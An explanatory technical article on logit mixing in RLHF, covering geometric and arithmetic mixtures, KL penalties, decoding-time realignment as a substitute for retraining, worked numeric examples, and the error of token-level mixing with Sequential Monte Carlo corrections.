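# Logit mixing in RLHF: what combining the output distributions of language models does to reward and drift

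## What does it mean to mix the logits of language models?

Logit mixing generates text from two or more language models at once. At every step, each model scores all the possible next pieces of text, and a program adds up the scores with chosen weights and uses the combined scores to pick the next piece. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their responses, people usually mix a model from before that training with the same model after it. Changing the weights changes how strongly the training affects the output.

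### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The word "unicorn", in an example from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, consists of the tokens "unic" and "#orn". Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

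p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σₛ exp(z(s))

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a language model also defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy.

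Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

### The models that RLHF produces

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes what became the standard training sequence. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a pretrained model, GPT-3, on demonstrations written by human labellers. In the second stage, a reward model learns from human comparisons of responses to give any response a single score. Finally, in policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model so that its responses score higher.

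That last stage does not maximise the score alone. It maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model, and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when p and q are identical, and it grows when p puts probability where q puts little. It is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. In practice, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, engineers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy, scoring the sampled tokens under both models and taking the difference of the log-probabilities. If the policy samples a token to which it gives probability 0.6 and the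 reference gives 0.1, that token adds log 6, or 1.79 nats, to the estimate. With β at 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.18.

RLHF penalises drift because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference will produce responses that score well without being good. InstructGPT's developers added the penalty for this reason. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe two early findings. Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that models which drifted further earned more reward but wrote less natural text. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models to different amounts of drift and asked people to judge the summaries, which improved at first and then got worse as the models overfitted the reward. If the penalty's weight, β, is too large, the policy hardly leaves the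 reference and learns little from the feedback.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains on human comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The penalised objective above has a known optimum, in which each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that solving this formula for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of the response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That log-ratio is the implicit reward. The prompt term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the policy can be trained with an ordinary cross-entropy loss on the comparisons. The loss includes the reference model, so it still pulls the policy towards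 that model.

In another variant, a program that checks each answer, for instance in mathematics, replaces the reward model. The KL penalty is less common there. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 training recipes without one. He also reports that in TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that he worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version omits it. He considers checked rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Drift from the reference can still be measured when training does not penalise it.

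### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Let p₀ be the reference model's distribution over the next token and p₁ the trained model's, with logits z₀ and z₁. The mixing weight λ is the weight on the trained model:

z(t) = (1 − λ) z₀(t) + λ z₁(t)

At λ = 0, the program samples from the reference model, and at λ = 1, it samples from the trained model. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the trained model.

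To see what the sum does to probabilities, note that each logit is the log of the corresponding probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. The mixed logit is therefore (1 − λ) log p₀(t) + λ log p₁(t), plus another constant, which softmax removes. What remains is

g(t) = p₀(t)^(1−λ) × p₁(t)^λ / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the geometric mixture, and Liu, Guo and colleagues prove its equality with the softmax of the weighted logits as the basis of their method. The equality holds for one token at a time. Whether a chain of such steps gives the geometric mixture of whole responses is a separate matter, and in general it does not.

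The obvious alternative is to average the probabilities themselves:

a(t) = (1 − λ) p₀(t) + λ p₁(t)

To sample from this arithmetic mixture, a program can toss a weighted coin before each token to choose a model, then draw the token from that model alone. This method doesn't work for the geometric mixture, because Z depends on both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. In the geometric mixture, the log-odds between any two tokens (the log of the ratio of their probabilities) is the weighted average of the two models' log-odds.

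Both mixtures are compromises in an exact sense. Among all distributions p, the geometric mixture minimises

(1 − λ) KL(p ‖ p₀) + λ KL(p ‖ p₁)

The geometric mixture g minimises the weighted sum (1 − λ) KL(p ‖ p₀) + λ KL(p ‖ p₁), and *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the proof for any number of models. Because the weights sum to one, the p log p terms combine into one, and the remaining terms combine into the log of the product p₀^(1−λ) × p₁^λ, which equals gZ. The sum is therefore KL(p ‖ g) − log Z. Only the first term depends on p, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p = g. The arithmetic mixture minimises the sum with the arguments exchanged, (1 − λ) KL(p₀ ‖ p) + λ KL(p₁ ‖ p). The RLHF penalty has the policy first and the reference second, as in the first sum, so the geometric mixture fits it. This is why logit mixing can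 stand in for retraining with a different KL penalty.

### A worked example

The table uses a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and equal weights (λ = 0.5). In the upper half, the two models rank the tokens in opposite orders. In the lower half, the trained model's probability for token A has fallen to nearly zero.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
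| Trained model | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Arithmetic mixture | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Trained model, altered | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0.600 |
| Geometric mixture with altered model | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic mixture with altered model | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the upper half, the geometric calculation for A is the square root of 0.6 × 0.1, which is 0.245. B gives 0.300 and C gives 0.245. Dividing each value by their sum, 0.790, gives 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. Token B has the highest probability, although neither model ranks it first, because both models give it a fairly high probability. In the arithmetic mixture, B has the lowest probability.

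The claim about divergences also holds for these numbers. The average KL divergence from the mixture to the two models is 0.236 nats for the geometric mixture and 0.250 for the arithmetic one. In the other direction, from the models to the mixture, the arithmetic mixture has the lower average, at 0.198 nats compared with 0.212. Both gaps are small, and the choice of mixture makes much difference only when two models disagree more sharply than these do.

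The arithmetic and geometric mixtures differ in the lower half. Token A keeps 30% in the arithmetic mixture, half of what the reference gives it, and would keep that much however low the trained model's probability fell. In the geometric mixture it drops to 4%, because a probability near zero has a large negative logarithm that no ordinary probability from the other model can offset in the average. *LAPO* (Gan and Zhu, 2026), a paper on mixing during training, describes this effect as a veto. The veto is soft, and its strength depends on the weight. At λ = 0.1, token A would still have about 42% in the geometric mixture, compared with 54% in the arithmetic mixture.

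Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare the arithmetic mixture to a logical "or" and the geometric mixture to a logical "and". They also prove that, at equal weights, neither mixture gives an outcome a log-probability below the average of the models' log-probabilities. Both mixtures belong to a continuous family of generalised means, and this guarantee holds for the means between them but fails outside that range. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the same family of means from a family of divergences, where each mean minimises the weighted sum of one divergence.

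The veto helps when the token it suppresses is a bad one. If training has made an insult unlikely, giving the trained model half the weight is enough to keep the insult rare. But if training has accidentally suppressed a correct answer, the mixture suppresses it too. The mixture also suppresses a good answer that the model learned in training if the reference model gives it almost no probability. So we should not expect either mixture to be better on every task. On five small prediction tasks with GPT-2, *Information from coincidences* (2026) found the geometric mixture better on two, the arithmetic mixture better on two and no clear difference on the fifth. Gan and Zhu, however, measured an advantage for averaging logits on mathematics problems.

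### Where the technique comes from

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed multiplying the distributions of several simple models, or "experts", and renormalising. For sentences, one expert might enforce agreement in tense and another agreement in number, so only sentences acceptable to both would keep a high probability. He also pointed out that such a product can be much sharper than any of its experts, which an arithmetic mixture cannot be. Hinton gave each expert an exponent of 1, whereas the exponents in logit mixing sum to 1. Mixing the logits of two identical models therefore returns their shared distribution, while Hinton's product would square it and make it sharper.

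Machine translation researchers used a similar sum in the 2010s. *On Using Monolingual Corpora in Neural Machine Translation* (Gulcehre et al., 2015) combines a translation model with a language model of the target language. The simplest version, shallow fusion, multiplies the language model's log-probabilities by a weight and adds them to the translation model's. *NVIDIA NeMo Neural Machine Translation Systems for English-German and English-Russian News* (2021) reports that small weights, between 0.05 and 0.1, worked well.

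*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) next used logit mixing to steer a model away from toxic text. It left the base model unchanged and added to its logits twice the difference between the logits of an expert, fine-tuned on harmless comments, and those of an anti-expert, fine-tuned on toxic ones. For GPT-2 Large, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to about 13%, while perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, rose from 25 to 32. The method still worked when the expert and anti-expert were far smaller than the base model. One of the weights is negative, but they still total 1 (1 for the base, 2 for the expert, −2 for the anti-expert), so the identity with KL divergences still holds. It holds for the same reason when λ exceeds 1.

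Contrastive decoding subtracts the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert", so the weights are 1 and −1 and sum to zero. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) treats sums of models as minimisers of weighted KL divergences, but its theorem requires the weights to have a positive sum. When the sum is zero, the terms in p log p cancel, and the minimum puts all the probability on the token with the highest ratio of expert to amateur probability, however unlikely that token is. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in a passage where the sensible continuation was "1961" but "NetMessage" scored highest. The expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, and the amateur's probability was tens of thousands of times smaller. To avoid this, Li and colleagues considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability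 of the expert's most likely token.

### Mixing at decoding time and during training

Most of these methods mix at decoding time, combining trained models as they generate text. Liu, Guo and colleagues do this with a reference model and an aligned one. At each step, both models process the same text, and the program combines their logits, samples a token and adds it to the text for both models. Changing λ requires no training, so one pair of models can produce a range of behaviour. Generating each response takes roughly twice the time and memory needed with one model. The models must also share a vocabulary, because there is no direct way to add scores for tokens that only one of them has.

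Mixing during training is different because it changes what the model learns. Gan and Zhu sample responses from the mixture of a frozen reference and a model in training, reward the correct ones, and update only the model in training. The rewards come from automatic checks of the answers, not human feedback. The updates improve the mixture, so the model in training doesn't have to learn what the reference already does well.

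Earlier work on translation shows how far this division of labour can go. *Simple Fusion* (Stahlberg, Cross and Stoyanov, 2018) trained a translation model from scratch while a fixed language model contributed to every prediction. The combined system translated better than an ordinary one on all four of the paper's test sets. But without the language model, the translation model from the English–Turkish experiment had a perplexity of 114, compared with 23 for a translation model trained alone.

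## Why can mixing stand in for retraining with a different KL penalty?

Changing β ordinarily means training the model again, because β is part of the training objective. Mixing can replace the new run because, for a fixed reward and reference model, the best policies for different values of β form a single curve that starts at the reference. Two points on the curve determine all the others, so the reference model and one trained model are enough.

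### The best policy at one KL strength

Take a single prompt. Let y stand for a whole response, π₀(y) for its probability under the reference model and r(y) for its reward. In this notation, the penalised RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The optimum on which DPO relies then takes this form:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β )

To see why no policy does better, use the same formula solved for the reward:

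r(y) = β log( π₁(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z

Now put this expression into J. The penalty contains β log(π/π₀), so the reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π₁)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π₁ and positive otherwise, so only π₁ maximizes the objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* and *Direct Preference Optimization* both give this proof. The last formula also shows that any other policy scores lower than π₁ by β times its divergence from π₁.

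With a very large β, the exponent is close to zero and the policy stays close to the reference. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference can produce. For values in between, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference, and a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the formula to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975.

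Nobody can compute π₁ directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore trains a neural network to approximate π₁. The derivation that follows assumes that training reaches this optimum, which Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call a simplifying assumption in *How to post-train on a surrogate*.

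### From one trained model to other KL strengths

Suppose that training at strength β has produced π₁ and that we would like to know what training at strength β/λ would have produced. By the same formula, the answer is

π_λ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( λ r(y)/β )

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". This still contains the reward. But the trained model already tells us what exp(r(y)/β) is, namely Z π₁(y)/π₀(y). Raising that to the power λ and substituting it gives

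π_λ(y) ∝ π₀(y) × ( π₁(y)/π₀(y) )^λ = π₀(y)^(1−λ) × π₁(y)^λ

The factor Z^λ is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Retraining would therefore have produced the geometric mixture of the reference and the trained model, with weight λ on the trained model. Liu and colleagues derived this result and built decoding-time realignment (DeRa) on it.

If the original run used β = 0.1, a weight of λ = 0.5 corresponds to a run at 0.2, and a weight of 2 to a run at 0.05. At λ = 0, the KL strength is infinite. The derivation also allows λ to exceed 1, since β/λ is then a smaller penalty. The formula doesn't require a reward model, because the ratio of the two models' probabilities contains all the reward information it needs, so we can also apply it to a model trained with DPO. We don't need β to sample from the mixture, only to work out which KL strength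 it corresponds to.

Mixing can stand in for retraining only if the weights sum to one. If the reference keeps a weight of 1 and the trained model is added with a weight of 0.5, the product is π₀(y)^1.5 × exp(0.5 r(y)/β). Wang and colleagues show that policies of this kind solve a different problem, where the penalty measures drift from a sharpened or flattened version of the reference. Here the exponent of 1.5 sharpens the reference, so responses that were already likely under it gain probability whether or not their reward is high.

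The formula for π_λ still requires a sum over all responses. DeRa avoids this by applying the formula to one token at a time, so the sum runs only over the vocabulary. This is ordinary logit mixing, in which each token is drawn from the softmax of (1 − λ) z₀ + λ z₁. Liu and colleagues describe it as an approximation, because rescaling at every token differs from rescaling once over whole responses.

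In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) solve a related problem defined for each token, weighing the token's expected gain in reward against its drift from the reference model. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a token by an exponential of the expected reward if the reference model wrote the rest of the response. They train a second network to predict that reward and add its output to the logits of a frozen model. They note that this problem is more restrictive than the whole-response problem of RLHF. Its exact solution therefore does not make DeRa's token-level step exact.

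### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is the least likely one. If training uses β = 0.5, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and their products with the reference probabilities are 0.70, 1.48 and 5.46. Dividing these products by their sum, 7.64, gives the trained model's probabilities, shown in the row for λ = 1.

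| λ | KL strength β/λ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.538 | 0.253 | 0.209 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.194 | 0.249 | 0.557 | 1.36 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.962 | 1.96 | 2.11 |

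We can compute the row for λ = 0.5 by solving the training problem again at β = 1, with multipliers of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. We can also compute it without the rewards, by multiplying each response's two probabilities together and taking the square root. This gives √(0.7 × 0.092) = 0.253 for the first response, and 0.197 and 0.267 for the other two. After rescaling, both methods give 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373.

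Giving the trained model half the weight keeps about half of its reward gain (0.62 of 1.22) but causes only 28% of its drift. Moving the first quarter of the way from the reference to the trained model adds about as much reward as moving the last quarter (0.27 and 0.26), but the last quarter causes about six times as much drift (0.45 nats, compared with 0.07).

### Why the first nats buy the most reward

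If τ = λ/β and Z(τ) is the sum of π₀(y) exp(τ r(y)) over all responses y, then the first derivative of log Z(τ) is the expected reward under the mixture, and the second is the variance of that reward, Var(r). The expected reward along every such path therefore rises at a rate of Var(r) per unit of τ.

The drift is τ times the expected reward, minus log Z(τ), as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives. When we differentiate this, the two terms in the expected reward cancel and τ Var(r) remains. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, state both results as integrals along the path. Per unit of λ, they become

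change in expected reward = Var(r) / β

change in drift = λ Var(r) / β²

where Var(r) is the variance under the mixture at that λ. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope of reward against drift:

reward gained per nat = β/λ

The variance cancels out, so the slope at a given λ equals the corresponding KL strength, β/λ, however the rewards are distributed, as long as they vary at all. This makes sense because a policy trained with a KL strength of β/λ keeps moving while another nat of KL adds more than β/λ to the reward, and stops when it adds exactly β/λ. In the example, the slope is 2 at λ = 0.25, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 0.5 at the trained model.

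Near the reference, the slope has no upper limit. A small step shifts probability towards better responses straight away, so reward rises in proportion to λ. Drift starts at its minimum of zero, where the curve is flat, and so it grows only with the square of λ. Eliminating λ from the two approximations shows that the reward gain near the reference is about

√( 2 × Var(r) × drift )

with the variance taken under the reference. If rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference, the variance stays the same along the path and the square-root law holds at any distance. Bai and colleagues observed such a relation in 2022, when reward during RLHF rose roughly in a straight line against the square root of the KL divergence. The formula offers a possible explanation, though an incomplete one, because a model partway through training need not lie on the path of best policies.

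The variance also determines how evenly the reward increases with λ. In the three-response example, the variance rises from 0.44 at the reference to 0.73 at λ = 0.5, then falls to 0.42 at λ = 1, so the reward grows fastest in the middle. In other cases, a weight of 0.5 may not give half of the gain in reward.

Zhou and colleagues calculated the path for real models, using rewards from automatic checks of answers rather than human feedback. Instead of training a model, they took 48 responses to each prompt and reweighted them by the exponential of the reward. On the MATH benchmark, with responses from Qwen3-8B, a reweighting strength corresponding to β = 0.25 raised the average reward by 0.298, out of a possible 0.325. A quarter of that strength, which is what λ = 0.25 would give, raised it by 0.118. Their figures imply a drift of 0.447 nats at full strength and 0.056 at a quarter, so a quarter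 of the weight would keep 40% of the gain with 13% of the drift. These averages cover only the 55 of 128 prompts with both correct and incorrect sampled answers, because reweighting changes nothing when all the rewards are equal.

The same figures show the variance falling, as it must with rewards of 0 and 1 once most of the probability is on correct answers. At full strength, the approximation that treats the variance as constant therefore predicts a gain of 0.539, nearly twice the true gain. The test confirms the algebra on realistic distributions of responses, but it does not measure how close an actual training run comes to the optimum.

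### Why the geometric path can never do worse

An obvious alternative to a geometric mixture is to choose one of the two models at random for each response. In the three-response example, using the trained model for 51% of responses gives an expected reward of 1.02, the same as the geometric mixture with λ = 0.5. The drift is 0.35 nats, slightly more than the geometric mixture's 0.34.

No policy can reach that reward with less drift than the geometric mixture. The mixture π_λ is the best policy at the price β/λ, and any other policy π falls short of it by β/λ times KL(π ‖ π_λ). If π earns the same expected reward, the whole shortfall must come from the penalty. The extra drift of π is therefore exactly

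KL(π ‖ π_λ)

which can't be negative. For the random choice it is 0.016 nats. By the same argument, a policy with the same drift as π_λ cannot earn more reward. Sweeping λ thus traces the reward–KL frontier, as Wang and colleagues also note. The result extends to averages over many prompts, because a nat has the same price on each of them.

Logit mixing has only a small advantage over random choice here, and most of the reduction in drift would come from either kind of mixing. If drift grew in proportion to the share of responses from the trained model, random choice would drift 0.61 nats from the reference. It drifts much less because KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence of an average from the reference is at most the average of the divergences. Random choice also runs only one model for each response, while logit mixing runs two. However, in this example it produces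 too many of the extreme responses. It gives the worst response a probability of 0.39, compared with 0.35 in the geometric mixture, and the middle response 0.20 instead of 0.27.

The gap widens when the trained model is further from the reference model. With β = 0.1 in the same example, training puts almost all the probability on the third response. Random choice then needs 0.40 nats to reach a reward of 1.02. The geometric path still needs 0.34 nats, because the more strongly trained model lies further along the same curve. A weight of λ = 0.1 now gives the same policy as λ = 0.5 did before.

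Some methods come close to the frontier without a trained model. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws several responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of responses, comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal drift, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Wang and colleagues note that this result assumes uniformly distributed rewards. These methods score complete responses with a reward model, whereas DeRa runs a second language model at every token.

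The guarantee for the geometric path applies to the reward that training optimised. If that reward is flawed, a better trade-off between it and drift may help little. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that explicit KL penalties gave more proxy reward at the same drift but no more true reward.

### The reference model as a prior

The formula for the best policy has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence that the reward provides about a response, and the best policy is the posterior.

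In the three-response example, the first response is seven times as likely as the third under the reference. The evidence favours the third by a factor of 54.6, so the posterior odds are 7.8 to 1 in its favour. The mixing weight λ is an exponent on that factor, so at λ = 0.5 the factor falls to its square root, 7.39, and the two responses become almost equally likely. At λ = 2 the evidence counts twice, as if a second, independent observation had agreed with the first. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes β in similar terms, with a strong penalty corresponding to a modest update and a very weak one to treating the reward as if it were certain.

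Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be a fault even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should produce a range of text. This argument is less convincing for tasks where people want one best answer. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for this view in translation and summarisation. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor. One could accept the closed form and still prefer a policy close to collapse for such tasks, by choosing a small β or a large λ.

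Mixing can adjust the strength of a preference only if training left some probability on the responses it discouraged. Korbak and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never use a curse word. The posterior gives zero probability to every response that breaks the rule and leaves the others in their original proportions. Mixing this policy with the reference gives the same policy for every λ above zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

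The Bayesian reading also separates two tasks that the phrase "training for reward" combines, defining the target distribution and sampling from it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes sampling possible by training a network to approximate the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. Decoding-time methods instead change how an existing model generates text, most simply by discarding unacceptable responses and sampling again. DeRa uses both approaches, taking a trained network's approximation of one posterior and using it to sample from posteriors with weaker or stronger evidence.

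Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading gives little guidance on choosing β, and hence λ, and that they had no explanation for the square-root relation between drift and reward. The reading does show that a policy can go wrong in two separate ways, through a badly chosen target or a poor approximation of it. Changing λ addresses only the first, and only when the target gives the evidence from the reward too much or too little weight. If the reward is higher for the wrong responses, every mixture with a positive λ shifts probability toward them, though at a small λ the reference model may still keep the right responses more likely.

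## When does the equivalence break down?

Mixing gives the same policy as retraining if it combines the probabilities of whole responses and training has reached the exact optimum. In practice, decoding programs mix one token at a time, which produces the wrong distribution even from perfectly trained models. Training also stops short of the optimum, so the mixture is the best policy for a somewhat different reward from the one used in training.

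### Mixing tokens instead of responses

Suppose a program has written a prefix h and must choose the next token v. Under the exact mixture, the probability of v is the combined probability of all the responses that begin with h followed by v. Each of them consists of the prefix, v and some continuation c. The factor for v is the same in all of them, so it comes out of the sum:

exact weight of v = p₀(v|h)^(1−λ) × p₁(v|h)^λ × F(v)

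F(v) = Σ_c p₀(c|h,v)^(1−λ) × p₁(c|h,v)^λ

Token-level mixing leaves out F. For λ between 0 and 1, F measures how much the two models' continuations overlap. It is 1 if the models agree about everything after v, and it falls towards 0 as they disagree more. Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, prove a similar decomposition and call the missing factor the future correction. Computing F exactly is as hard as computing the normalising constant for whole responses, because F sums over every possible continuation.

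For example, suppose both models give the first tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, their predictions are identical. After B, the reference model gives X 0.9 and Y 0.1, and the trained model gives X 0.1 and Y 0.9. At equal weights, F is 1 for A and √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6 for B. The exact mixture therefore picks A with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625, while token-level mixing picks it with probability 0.5.

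| Distribution | A | B, then X | B, then Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| Trained model | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Exact mixture, λ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Token-level mixture, λ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Exact mixture, λ = 2 | 0.110 | 0.001 | 0.889 |
| Token-level mixture, λ = 2 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.499 |

Token-level mixing enters B, the branch where the models differ, more often than the exact mixture does, which adds drift without adding reward. With β = 1, the trained model is optimal for rewards of 0 for A, −2.2 for B then X, and +2.2 for B then Y. At λ = 0.5, both mixtures have an expected reward of zero, but the exact mixture drifts 0.223 nats from the reference and the token-level mixture drifts 0.255.

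When λ exceeds 1, the error changes direction, because F is at least 1 and grows as the models disagree more. In the example at λ = 2, F is 8.1 for B, so the exact mixture starts with B 89% of the time, while token-level mixing still does so only half the time. Retraining at half the KL strength would raise the expected reward from 0.88 to 1.95, but token-level mixing reaches only 1.10. The example is deliberately extreme, and Liu and colleagues found much closer agreement with retrained models on a real summarisation task, even at some weights above 1.

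Token-level mixing is exact at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where F is the sum of one model's probabilities. It is also exact whenever F is the same for every possible next token, because a common factor cancels. So two models can disagree a great deal without causing an error, as long as they disagree equally after every possible next token.

The same problem arises when people sharpen a single model by raising its probabilities to a power above 1. Lowering the sampling temperature does this token by token, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the result differs from raising the probabilities of whole responses to that power. The whole-response version favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, whereas low temperature favours tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to low temperature normalising the probabilities at every token.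 *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the factor that low temperature leaves out and shows that the two methods agree at the last token, because nothing follows it. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the condition for agreement at earlier tokens, which is again that the factor must be the same for every possible next token.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* describes an experiment that multiplied GPT-2's probabilities under two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find physicists who were also authors. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", compared with multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. Many completions of either prompt can begin with "a", so that token gets a high probability under both, whatever follows it. Across 200 completions, the whole-completion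 scores had a correlation of 0.958 with GPT-2's scores under a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is not distinguishable from zero. The error is probably larger here than it would be when mixing a model with a lightly RLHF-trained version of itself, because these two prompts call for quite different names.

Tan and colleagues also bound the error. If λ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities never exceeds s in size for any token, the total variation distance between the token-level and exact distributions over responses of T tokens is at most

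s × T(T − 1) / 2

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it cannot exceed 1. For 100 tokens, the bound falls below 1 only if s is below about 0.0002. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing for responses of ordinary length, although the actual error may be small.

### Correcting the token-level error

A program that mixes logits already computes the values needed to correct the error. At each step, it divides the mixed weights by their sum, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. The exact mixture omits these divisions, so the exact probability of a complete response is proportional to its token-level probability times the product of its Z values. In the example, Z is 0.6 at the step after B and 1 at every other step. Multiplying B's token-level probability by 0.6 and rescaling gives A its exact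 probability of 0.625.

One could generate many responses by token-level mixing and choose among them with these products as weights. For long responses, however, one or two samples usually get nearly all the weight. The number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the exact mixture to the token-level mixture.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation. It extends several partial responses in parallel and multiplies each one's weight by the Z from the latest step. When the weights become too uneven, it redraws the set in proportion to them, which mostly replaces poor partial responses with copies of better ones. The results converge to the exact mixture as the number of parallel responses grows. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* used ten parallel responses to combine models of 7 to 14 billion parameters,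 or one such model under two prompts. In the experiments that multiplied probabilities, accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation to the exact product was closer. With ten partial responses and two models, though, every step requires 20 next-token predictions instead of two.

*Power-SMC* applies the same idea to a single sharpened model. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that such samplers do not accurately reproduce the whole-response distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Mixing a reference model with a lightly trained one may be easier, because Z stays close to 1 wherever the two models agree.

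Another approach is to train a network to predict the rewards that could follow each token. The exact weight of a token is its reference probability times the average of exp(λr/β) over the reference model's possible completions. Mudgal and colleagues train their network to predict the average reward instead, so one network works for every λ. But the average doesn't reflect how much the reward varies. Suppose two tokens have the same reference probability, and one always leads to a reward of 1 while the other leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Their average rewards are the same, so the method treats them alike. At λ/β = 2, the averages of exp(λr/β) are 7.4 and 27.8, so the exact policy prefers the second token by almost four to one.

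Mudgal and colleagues also use the network to choose between multi-token blocks. The program samples several blocks from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and continues from there. This matched the reward of best-of-n sampling with up to ten times fewer samples at a time. The method isn't designed to find the optimum of the whole-response objective.

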